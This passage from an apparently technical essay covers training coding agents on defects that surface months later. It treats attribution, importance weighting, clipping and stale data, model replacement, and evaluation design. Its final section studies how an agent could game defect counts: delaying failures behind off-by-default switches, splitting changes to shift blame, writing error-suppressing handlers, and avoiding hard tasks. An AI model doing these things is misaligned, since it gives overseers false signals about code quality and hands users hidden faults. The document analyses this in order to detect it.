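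HCAPO and RELACE also have a problem when a change is wrongly blamed for a defect. Both scale their scores to an average within the trajectory, so unless every step scores the same, some step scores above average even though the change didn't cause the defect. The unscaled ratios would be more useful here. If describing the defect to the model barely changes the probability of any step in the trajectory, the trainer has a reason to doubt the attribution and recheck it before penalising anything.

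## Using feedback that arrives after the agent has been retrained or replaced

Suppose attribution and credit assignment both work, and on day 125 the trainer has a correct penalty for the step that left out the check. An old policy made that choice on day 0, but the update has to go to whatever model is in training now.

### How far the policy has moved by day 125

At Cursor's pace of one new version every five hours, a policy would go through 600 versions between day 0 and day 125. Whole coding models also seem to be replaced within months rather than years, judging by the bug-tracing studies, though good figures are hard to find. Risse and Böhme's 2026 experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Kondo and colleagues were using Claude Sonnet 5 the same year. By comparison, half of the known kernel bugs lasted more than 0.7 years.

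Suppose a company replaces its model every 90 days, and one model wrote the 10,000 changes in the earlier example at a steady rate over that time. Although 30% of defects surface within 90 days of the merge, changes merged near the end have had only a few days for their defects to surface. If a hidden defect is equally likely to surface on any day, about 16% of the defects, or 32 of the 200, will have surfaced by the time the next model takes over. Most feedback on these changes would therefore arrive after the company had replaced the model that wrote them.

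### Correcting old data with importance weights

The textbook correction gives each old change an *importance weight*, the probability of the action taken under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy left out the check 20% of the time and the new one leaves it out 5% of the time. Each old change without the check then gets a weight of 0.25, and each one with it gets about 1.19. The defect rates were 6% without the check and 1% with it, so the weighted average is 1.25%, which is the correct defect rate for the new policy if nothing else has changed.

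A whole trajectory needs the product of the weights for all its tokens:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

The probabilities of the tools' outputs cancel out of this product, as long as each command still behaves as it did on day 0.

Weighting each trajectory by the product of its per-token probability ratios gives estimates that are correct on average, but the weights vary enormously between trajectories. Suppose the old and new policies assign the same probability to 99 of every 100 tokens in a trajectory, and the new policy is half as likely to choose the remaining one. Over 1,000 tokens, the weight falls to 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000. Other trajectories get very large weights to compensate, and a few of them dominate the average.

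The *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, measures how many equally weighted trajectories would be as informative as the weighted set. If the weights correct only for the check, the effective sample size is about 88% of the number of old trajectories. If each of $T$ tokens also adds an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the logarithm of the weight, the share of the data that remains effective is about $e^{-T\sigma^2}$.

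| Tokens | Standard deviation per token | Effective share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 1 in 72 billion |

In the first row, 10,000 changes count as about 820, and the 60 known defects count as about five. In the second row, all 10,000 changes count as less than one. A coding agent can easily write more than 1,000 tokens in 40 steps, so the third row may be the most realistic.

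### Clipping, capping and age limits

Practical methods accept some bias in exchange for steadier updates. *Clipping*, the standard safeguard in PPO and GRPO, considers each token separately. With $\rho$ as the token's weight and $A$ as its advantage, the training objective uses

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

With the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.2, a penalised token stops affecting the update once the new policy is less than 80% as likely as the old one to write it, and a rewarded token stops once the new policy is more than 120% as likely. This discards the tokens on which the policies differ most. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, examined 90 million training tokens and found that the discarded tokens tend to be the ones where the model was least certain what to write. The token that begins a check for empty input could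 well be one of them.

Clipping also limits the policy ratio in only one direction for each sign of the advantage. If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to write a penalised token, the penalty triples and nothing limits it. *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) warns that a very stale update can therefore remain poorly controlled, and narrows the clipping range for the tokens with the largest mismatch.

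*Capping* limits large weights without removing the token. Suppose the new policy leaves out the check 60% of the time, so omissions should get a weight of 3 and inclusions 0.5. The new policy's true defect rate is 4%. If the trainer caps the weights at 1 and rescales them to average 1, the estimate is only 2.7%. Capped data describe a policy between the old and new ones, and they underrepresent the behaviors that have become more common under the new policy.

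V-trace, a correction introduced in 2018 for the game-playing system IMPALA, caps the weights in two places. One cap limits the weight of each step's own correction, and the other limits the factors that carry later corrections back to earlier steps. *BRACE* (2026) adapts V-trace to language models with caps of 1.2 and 1.1, over a window of 100 model-written tokens. The window is necessary because even factors of 1.1 multiply to about 14,000 over 100 tokens. Beyond the window, it uses a learned estimate of the return, so any error in that estimate becomes bias.

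The simplest protection is an age limit on training data. The model described in *Motif 3* (2026) trained on data at most one step old, with weights kept between 0.2 and 5. *Li2SAO* (2026) allows a lag of eight versions on software engineering tasks. But a strict limit removes hard problems disproportionately, because they take longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when the model is updated. In *DORA* (2026), answers that were one version old passed 55.6% of the time, against 58.9% for fresh ones, but the gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty.

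An age limit on feedback is more harmful for late defects. At Cursor's pace, eight versions take 40 hours, so an eight-version limit would discard the penalty for A and nearly all other penalties for late defects. A 90-day limit would keep the penalties for defects that surface within 90 days, but it would train the agent as if later ones didn't exist.

### How stale the data can be

Nearly all the evidence on stale data comes from *asynchronous training*, in which some machines generate new attempts while others update the model, so each attempt is slightly out of date when the trainer uses it. *Laminar* (2025) describes a system in which this lag is typically under three model versions.

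*AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested longer lags. Ordinary PPO calculates the weights from the old policy and also centres the clipping range on it, which keeps the model close to its old behaviour. AReaL still calculates the weights from the old policy but centres the clipping range on a recent one. The idea comes from *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021), which tested it on 16 video games and found that performance fell little until the data were about eight iterations old.

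AReaL's results on a mathematics test were similar. A small model scored 42.0 when trained on fresh data, 41.0 when the data could be up to eight training steps old, and 36.9 with no limit on the data's age. These are single runs, and ordinary PPO scored lower with a four-step limit (23.3) than with an eight-step limit (35.7), so small differences mean little.

Zheng and colleagues trained only on data at least 256 updates old. Without clipping, the model learned well at first, sometimes matching training on fresh data, and then collapsed. Their method, M2PO, removes the tokens with the most extreme weights until the mean square of the remaining log-weights falls below 0.04. It matched training on fresh data with models of up to 32 billion parameters. A mean square of 0.04 corresponds to a typical log-weight of 0.2 per token. At that level, weights for whole trajectories would be useless,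 but M2PO avoids this by weighting each token separately.

That shortcut has a flaw, which Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) identified in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* by using each batch for 1,024 updates. A token's own weight doesn't show whether the new policy would have reached that point. Suppose the old agent put A's function in a file that the new agent would almost never choose. Given that start, the new agent may still be likely to write the rest of the old code, so training keeps penalising that code at nearly full strength. In the paper's experiments, this made training collapse. Removing only the tokens that had become extremely unlikely did not help, but removing the tokens that followed them did.

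The μ-GRPO method drops a whole penalised answer once any token in it has become less than one ten-thousandth as likely as before, and allows weights of up to 5. The table compares average scores on five mathematics tests.

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per batch | GRPO, 1,024 updates | μ-GRPO, 1,024 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 |
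| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 |

On programming problems, μ-GRPO scored 38.6%, about the same as ordinary GRPO's 39.3%, in less than half the time. Tian and colleagues report results for the version of each model that scored best on these same tests, so all these figures are somewhat inflated.

This matters for late defects because the collapse came from penalties, and most of the feedback a defect provides is penalties. The rule that prevents the collapse would also discard many of them, because it drops any trajectory containing a token to which the new model assigns an extremely low probability, and a long trajectory from a replaced model probably contains at least one.

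The number of updates is also a crude measure of how far a policy has moved. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each update, and the number of updates between refreshes of the policy that generates the data. In their main tests on two small Llama models, training was stable when the product of the two was at most 1.6 millionths and collapsed when it was at least 3.2 millionths. At the lowest of the four learning rates, training was stable with 16 updates between refreshes but collapsed with 32. Both numbers are far below the 1,024 in Tian and colleagues' runs. The models and safeguards differ, so a trainer can't assume that a number of updates found safe in one paper is safe elsewhere.

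A training run that will eventually collapse can also appear stable at first. The time to collapse was inversely proportional to the learning rate, so reducing the rate tenfold could delay collapse from update 32 to update 320 without preventing it.

### Why a replaced model is a different problem

Change A's feedback is 3,000 hours old, and these results cover much shorter periods. For programming tasks, Fu and colleagues allowed a lag of four training steps, which took their 14-billion-parameter model about 66 minutes. With DeepSeek-7B, Tian and colleagues took about 13 hours to generate the data and make 1,024 updates.

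The two policies in these experiments are also versions of the same model, often only hours apart. A replacement may have a different design and training data. It may also split text into different tokens, which leaves the ratio for a single token undefined. The trainer could compare the probabilities of whole pieces of text instead, but even small differences in tokenization can cause problems. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model trained partly as a coding agent, found it critical to store the exact tokens, because splitting the same text again can misalign actions and rewards.

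The new agent may also have different tools. Suppose it can search the whole repository with one command, while the old agent had to open files one by one. The old histories then contain situations the new agent will never be in, and no weight can correct for that.

Old data eventually become less useful for training, even when the same model generated them. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, the model's average score was 45.7 when it generated all the data at the start and used them for 4,096 updates, compared with 48.0 when it generated new data every 1,024 updates. A company whose model has been replaced can't generate new late defects on demand.

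### When delay is only a fixed cost

Delay looks less harmful in the theory of bandit problems, such as Spotify's choice of podcasts. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) studies how delay affects *regret*, the reward a learner loses by not always choosing the best option. Delay adds to the regret in *stochastic* problems, where each option has a fixed average reward, but multiplies it in *adversarial* problems, where rewards can change in any way over time.

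Suppose an agent chooses only whether to include the check, and starts by choosing at random. It makes 100 changes a day and every result takes 125 days, so it makes 12,500 choices before it learns anything. Half of them leave out the check, which raises the defect rate from 1% to 6% and causes about 310 avoidable defects. After that, results arrive at 100 a day, just as they would have without the delay, so the number of defects added by the delay stays at about 310 whether the agent goes on to write 50,000 changes or five million.

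If the rewards can change, the agent may be learning from results that no longer apply. *Adversarial Bandits with Multi-User Delayed Feedback* (2023) describes a later method whose regret after $T$ choices among $N$ options is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{(NT + D)\ln N}$$

where $D$ is the sum of all the delays, counted in choices. With two options and a delay of 12,500 choices each time, this bound is 79 times as high as with no delay. It covers the worst case, so the real loss could be much smaller.

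Late defects break the assumptions behind the fixed cost in several ways:

- The learner has to survive until the results arrive. If the company replaces the agent every 90 days and each new agent starts from scratch, no result ever arrives in time. Each agent then causes about 225 avoidable defects, and the total keeps growing.
- The options must keep the same average rewards. Leaving out the check becomes more dangerous as people add callers, and safer if the project starts requiring callers to filter out empty input.
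- The learner must be able to interpret silence, but late defects are censored. The setting in *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (2018) allows for this and, unlike an earlier one, doesn't assume that the learner knows how long rewards take to arrive.
- Delay must not affect which results come back. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes this assumption explicitly in its analysis of when training converges. Defects that surface slowly are often of a different kind from those that surface at once, race conditions being an example.

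### When the new model makes different mistakes

A trainer can avoid token probabilities by learning from old records which kinds of change cause defects. This works only if the causes of defects stay the same, and research on human-written code suggests that they change. For example, Sahar and colleagues report that McIntosh and Kamei's prediction models typically lost predictive power after a year. *Deep Incremental Learning of Imbalanced Data for Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction* (2023) divided projects' histories into three-month periods and measured how often one defective change followed another. This frequency was fairly steady for Mozilla but rose and fell in some other projects.

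Records from one project may not suit another either. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (Chitsazian, Sedighian Kashi and Nikanjam, 2023) cites a finding that, in as few as 55% of cases, a project's own prediction model had the same most important feature as a model trained on all the projects.

These studies describe teams and programs that mostly changed gradually. Switching to a new coding model changes the author of much of the code in one day, and it can affect a defect predictor in three ways:

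- **The new model has the same weakness less often.** If it leaves out the check 5% of the time instead of 20%, the predictor still scores each change correctly. Only the overall defect rate changes.
- **The same code means something else.** If the new model leaves out the check only after confirming that every caller filters out empty input, the defect rate for such changes might be 1%. The old predictor would still give 6% and penalise a careful decision.
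- **The new model makes new mistakes.** It might add checks that reject valid input. If the old records contain no such changes, the predictor can't identify them as risky.

Waiting for new defects to reveal the second and third problems would take months. Chitsazian and colleagues look for drift without new labels by monitoring which features of a change drive the predictor's output. If the output used to depend on the number of lines added and now depends on the number of files touched, that is a sign of drift. They tested this method on 20 open-source projects. Such a warning gives the trainer a reason to stop trusting the predictor, but it can't be used to work out what the new model's defects will be.

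### What old defect records can still train

The record of change A can still be useful to a trainer who will never update the policy that wrote it.

| Use | What A contributes | Main risk with a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Test generator | An example of an input that ordinary tests missed | The tests demand behaviour that the project never required |
| Supervised example | The situation on day 0, with the function written correctly | The correction relies on something that nobody knew on day 0 |
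| Review rule | An instruction to look for unhandled empty input | False alarms where callers already filter their input |
| Reward model | A faulty and a corrected version to rank | The model learns to prefer longer code |
| Defect predictor | One labelled change | Old warning signs no longer indicate defects |

Tests should stay useful longest, because they can check code no matter which model wrote it. When a trainer replays A's task with the new model, that model writes every token in the data, so the update needs no correction for the data's age. If the new model leaves out the check 5% of the time, about 40% of groups of ten attempts will contain at least one failure to learn from. If it never leaves out the check, it needs no update and the replay produces none.

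Supervised examples also don't need importance weights, because the trainer makes the corrected function more likely in the situation that the agent faced. But the 60 known defects would provide at most 60 such examples, and imitating them might teach the model to add this particular check without learning when code needs one. A test generator could use the same 60 records to produce many varied exercises.

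Rules, reward models and predictors need testing on the new model's own code changes before a trainer relies on them. No published experiment seems to have compared these five uses on late defects, so this section ranks them by how much each assumes about the new model.

### What to save on day 0

None of this is possible if the company has kept only the commit. For every trajectory, it should save:

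- **The model version.** If the company updates the model during a long task, one trajectory can contain the work of several versions. The system in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) tracks staleness token by token, so that training can ignore the oldest part of a trajectory and keep the rest.
- **The exact tokens and their probabilities.** These should come from the software that generated them, because training software can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. Fu and colleagues prove that a trajectory written by several versions is equivalent to one written by a single mixed policy, so one probability per token is enough for the weights.
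- **The full prompt.** This includes any hidden instructions and the settings that control how randomly the model chooses tokens.
- **The tools.** The trainer needs their versions, the commands the agent gave and the output it saw.
- **The repository state.** This means the starting commit, the installed libraries and a build that still runs.
- **The other attempts.** Failed and unmerged attempts provide a baseline. The GLM-5 team also records why each attempt failed and excludes those that failed because the test environment crashed.

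Tokens and probabilities take up much less space than copies of the model. At eight bytes per token, 10,000 trajectories of 10,000 tokens each need less than a gigabyte. A model with 32 billion parameters takes about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so keeping all 600 versions would take 38 terabytes. *GLM-5* calls it infeasible to keep a long history of old versions for calculating probabilities during training.

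A company should still keep the versions it releases to users, because the saved probabilities cover only what the agent wrote. In A's case, the agent didn't write the check, but COMA's baseline requires the probability that the old policy would have added it. To get that probability, the trainer has to run the old model again.

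## Checking that the trained agent causes fewer late defects

If the new agent has fewer known defects than the old one some months after the trainer has done all of this, the difference could have several causes. The agent may write better code, it may have received easier tasks, the tracing may have attributed its defects to other people's changes, or it may have learned to make mistakes that nobody finds. The trainer needs checks that distinguish these causes, and can run the first before training starts.

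### Planting defects with known causes

Bug collections with known origins, such as the Linux kernel's, can test whether a method finds the right change. They can't test the credit for single steps, because they contain no trajectories. A trainer can test both by planting defects:

1. Pick stored trajectories at random from changes that seem sound.
2. Alter one known step in each, for instance by deleting a check for empty input, and let the agent finish the task.
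3. Replay the repository's later changes on top until a test of the deleted behaviour fails.
4. Write a fix, run the whole procedure from failure to penalty, and compare its answer with the plant.

The fixes should vary as real ones do, with some only adding lines and others putting the check in the caller. As with the ElasticSearch bug, a few of the staged failures should not be caused by any change in the repository, so any change the procedure blames for them is a false positive.

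If the procedure finds the right change for 80% of the planted defects, and puts the largest penalty on the right step in 60% of those cases, it gets both right 48% of the time. For the 60 known defects in the earlier example, that would be about 29 useful penalties. With 200 planted defects, the trainer could estimate the 80% figure to within about 6 percentage points.

Planted defects may be easier to trace than real ones, because a deleted line is a simpler mistake than most programmers make. *BugPilot* (2025) produces more realistic training bugs by asking a coding agent to add a feature to a working repository and keeping the result if tests that used to pass now fail. The agent isn't told to break anything, so the bug comes from the same kind of oversight as a real one. To turn it into a late defect, the trainer would have to hide the failing tests until the replay reaches a later date.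 The drawback is that the trainer knows which change caused the bug but not which step. It makes sense to use planted bugs to test step credit and accidental ones to test attribution.

### Assigning tasks at random

Training on accurate blame may still not reduce late defects, so the trainer can test it by running the old and new agents side by side. A program assigns each task to one of the two at random, and the reviewers aren't told which. The trainer uses the same bug finders and tracing for both agents, then draws a survival curve for each agent's changes and compares the curves at equal ages of the changes.

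Comparing code of equal age matters because the old agent's code has usually been in use for longer. Suppose both agents have a true defect rate of 2%, and 30% of the defects still hidden surface every 90 days. The old agent's measured rate is 1.5% after 360 days, and the new agent's is 0.6% after 90 days. The new agent's measured rate is therefore 60% lower, even though the true rates are the same.

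The comparison needs at least the 2,300 changes per agent calculated earlier, and more if some labels are wrong. A company may not want to give half its work to the old agent if it believes that agent is worse. If it gives the old agent only 10% of tasks, it needs about 2.8 times as many changes in total to get the same precision as an even split.

Both agents may also work on the same code. If the new agent filters out empty input before calling the old agent's functions, the old agent's missing checks do less harm, and the difference between the two agents' defect rates shrinks. Assigning each repository to only one agent mostly avoids this, but changes in the same repository tend to succeed or fail together. With 100 changes per repository and a correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes, the trainer needs about twice as many changes as if the outcomes were independent.

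### Why merged code alone can mislead

Comparing code that agents and people have already merged takes much less effort, and several studies have done this. None assigned tasks at random, so their results reflect both the quality of the code and the kind of work each agent received.

In the earlier example, hard tasks lead to a defect 5% of the time and other tasks 1.25% of the time. If 30% of the old agent's tasks are hard but only 10% of the new agent's are, their defect rates are 2.4% and 1.6%. The new agent looks about a third better even though both write equally good code.

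This could explain some differences between commercial agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and followed the merged ones for 90 days. Maintainers reverted 6.1% of the merged pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those from people and 14.5% of those from Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. Kraishan acknowledges that users choose which agent gets which task and may give agents small, well-specified ones.

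The human and agent pull requests also came from partly different repositories. The human ones came from 810 repositories, where all five agents together had only 9,750 pull requests. The revert rate for Codex alone covers 17,756, so at least 45% of those must have come from repositories with no human pull requests for comparison. The revert counts are also rough. Kraishan looked for revert-style messages among later commits to each pull request's most-changed file. This method misses rewrites not labeled as reverts and may count reverts of someone else's change to that file.

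Reviewers also affect the comparison, because they decide which code enters it. In Kraishan's data, maintainers merged 83% of Codex's pull requests but 43% of Copilot's. If reviewers reject the worst work, the merged Copilot code was selected more strictly than the merged Codex code.

Some studies have no comparison group. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) ran static analysers before and after 302,600 commits by AI assistants in 6,299 repositories and found 484,366 new issues. Of these, 89.3% were *code smells*, meaning patterns that make code harder to maintain. Of the issues the study could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version. Without the same figures for human commits, we can't tell whether these results are unusually bad. The choice of measure also matters. Devin introduced the fewest issues per commit of the five assistants in this study but had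 the highest revert rate in Kraishan's.

### Code can last without being correct

Other studies measure how long merged lines stay unchanged. They usually report a *hazard ratio*, which compares how likely agent and human lines are to change at any given moment. A ratio of 0.8 means an agent line is 20% less likely to change than a human line of the same age.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman and Shihab, 2026) tested the belief that agents' code is disposable. The January version followed about 210,000 lines in 201 projects. By the end of 2025, later commits had changed 53.9% of the agents' lines and 69.3% of the humans' lines, and the hazard ratio was 0.84. A revised version followed every source line added by 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories. When each pull request counted equally, 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the humans' lines had been changed, and the hazard ratio was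 0.83. When each line counted equally, the ratio was 0.91 and no longer statistically significant.

Lasting longer doesn't mean that code has fewer defects. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) found that agents' lines in 182 repositories lasted about as long as human lines, with a ratio of 1.11 that was not significant. But the agents' lines received 46% or 49% more corrective changes, such as bug fixes (the paper gives both figures). Corrective work may therefore make up a larger share of the changes to agents' code even when the total amount of change is similar.

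Line survival can also miss a defect. The fix for A only adds lines, so every line the agent wrote on day 0 still counts as surviving, and none has received a corrective change.

### How measurement choices change the verdict

The most thorough check of these studies is by Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. They took the pull requests from *Will It Survive?* and removed third-party and machine-generated code, which left 644,177 lines. They ran 88 analyses, including some with the removed code put back. Half compared human code with code from Devin, which works on whole tasks alone. The other half compared human code with code from four agents that people supervise more closely.

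Devin's hazard ratio could be above or below 1. The table starts from an analysis that counts every line equally and compares lines across all repositories, which gives a ratio of 0.90. Each row changes one choice in the analysis.

| Change to the analysis | Devin's hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Keep third-party and generated files | 0.39 |
| Count only changes to the code's structure | 0.85 |
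| Compare lines only within the same repository | 1.06 |
| Count each pull request equally | 1.19 |
| Sample at most 20 files per pull request and 100 lines per file | 1.29 |
| Count each block of consecutive lines equally | 1.56 |
| Require at least eight months of follow-up | 1.70 |

A single pull request accounts for much of this. It added 36,537 lines, 41.7% of all Devin's lines, and later commits changed only 4.8% of the lines it added. Leaving it out raises the ratio from 0.90 to 1.42. Requiring eight months of follow-up also excludes it, along with 141 other pull requests. The extra months made almost no difference, since the remaining pull requests gave a ratio of 1.72 with only five months of follow-up.

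The 0.39 has a similar cause in the human code. Human pull requests added 96% of the third-party and generated lines, mostly in one bundled file. Projects regenerate such files in full, which makes human code look short-lived.

The result also depends on how a study tracks lines. Some studies check whether the same line number still belongs to the same commit, but a line's number changes whenever someone adds code above it. The January version of *Will It Survive?* seems to have used this method. In a manual check of 299 lines, about 36% of the changes this method reported were real, compared with 99% for a method that follows a line when it moves. On the same sampled lines, Devin's ratio was 0.99 with line numbers and 1.29 with the better method.

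Most of these differences could still be due to chance. Lines from one repository often change in the same commit, so the 644,177 lines contain far less information than the same number of independent observations would. The 95% confidence interval around the 0.90 is 0.88 to 0.91 if one ignores this dependence, but 0.43 to 1.89 if one accounts for it. When lines were treated as independent, 15 of the 22 analyses comparing Devin's code with human code across repositories found that Devin's code changed significantly sooner. Only 3 did when lines were grouped by repository, no more than Rahman and colleagues got after randomly shuffling the labels.

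None of the 22 within-repository analyses found a difference for Devin, but only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code. The comparison could reliably detect only ratios below 0.32 or above 3.13. If training an agent had halved the rate of change, a study of this size would probably have missed the effect.

The results for the other four agents were more consistent. Of 44 estimates, 42 were below 1, and the agents' code lasted significantly longer in 24 of the 44 analyses. That is more than chance would produce, although most of the effect came from Copilot. However, the data included only merged code, and the researchers didn't measure what type of task each agent had received.

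Xia and Miller's finding about corrective changes was less robust, because it depends on how commits are classified by purpose. Simple keyword rules label a commit corrective if its message begins with "fix:", whatever the commit does. One commit labeled this way mostly restyled 128 lines of Devin's code to satisfy a style checker. A version of Xia and Miller's analysis gave agents' code a ratio of 0.68 for corrective changes when the labels were based mainly on keywords, and 1.37 when they came from language models. Neither result was significant. The language models agreed with human labels much better than the keywords did, and 1.37 is not far from the 1.49 that Xia and Miller found, so their result may well be right, but these data don't confirm it.

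Randomly assigning tasks to the two agents would remove several of these problems, since both would get the same mix of tasks, repositories and reviewers. The trainer would still have to choose a unit of analysis and a follow-up period, and should do so before seeing the results. For late defects, the natural unit is the assigned task.

### Lower counts without better code

Even a well-run comparison measures only the defects that someone finds and traces. Training strengthens whatever behavior came before a high reward, so an agent could learn at least four ways to keep defects out of the count without intending to deceive.

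| How the count falls | Measurement that would reveal it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Failures come after the waiting period | The same tests and fuzzing on both agents' code on the day of merging | Only possible |
| Split work moves the blame elsewhere | Defects per assigned task and per repository, whoever is to blame | Only possible |
| The code suppresses errors | The share of deliberately bad inputs that produce a visible error or a correct result | The pattern is common in agents' code, but nobody has shown that a reward caused it |
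| The agent avoids hard tasks | Completion rates by difficulty, over all assigned tasks | Observed at Cursor, with a reward from user responses |

An agent can delay failures by putting new features behind a switch that is off by default, so that few people use them in the first 90 days. This makes it look more careful than it is, as in the earlier example of two equally careful agents, and waiting longer only partly corrects this. Suppose both agents have a true defect rate of 2%, but every 90 days 15% of the new agent's remaining hidden defects surface, compared with 30% of the old agent's. After 360 days the measured rates are about 1.0% and 1.5%, so the new agent still looks 37% better. Testing both agents' code on the day it is merged is more informative, because the results don't depend on when users arrive.

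The easiest way for an agent to lower its defect rate per change is to split its work into more changes. If an agent causes 200 defects in 10,000 tasks and makes one change per task, its defect rate is 2%. If it splits every task into three changes, the same 200 defects give a rate of 0.67%. The agent could also write a function without checks and leave the callers to other people, and a rerun test may then attribute the resulting defects to them, as it did to B. Counting all defects in a repository avoids both problems, provided the trainer assigned whole repositories at random. Xia and Miller's results also support counting this way, because corrective work, including work by human developers, tended to rise the month after agents wrote a larger share of a project's code.

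Coding agents already write code that suppresses errors. The most frequent issue in the commits that Liu and colleagues analysed, with 41,374 instances, was a broad exception handler, which catches every kind of error, including ones the programmer never expected. In one case, Claude Code wrote a handler for the web-archiving program ArchiveBox that ignored any failure to load a data file. People write such handlers too, and there is no evidence that any of these agents had been trained on late defects. But a reward that penalises only visible failures would encourage agents to write them. In A's case, users would have received a wrong average instead of a crash.

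The best evidence is for agents avoiding hard tasks, because Cursor's model learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. In the example with hard and easy tasks, an agent that declined every hard task would cut its defect rate from 2% to 1.25% but leave a fifth of the work undone. A trainer who counts only merged changes would see the lower defect rate but not the undone work.

If the trainer adds these measurements to the reward, the agent may learn to satisfy them too, so at least one should stay out of training. For example, people could review a random sample of each agent's changes. If the new agent's defect rate is 1%, a review that caught every defect in 500 changes per agent would find about ten from the old agent and five from the new one. Those counts are too small to confirm an improvement, but a review of that size would quickly reveal an agent that had begun to hide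 errors in a tenth of its changes.
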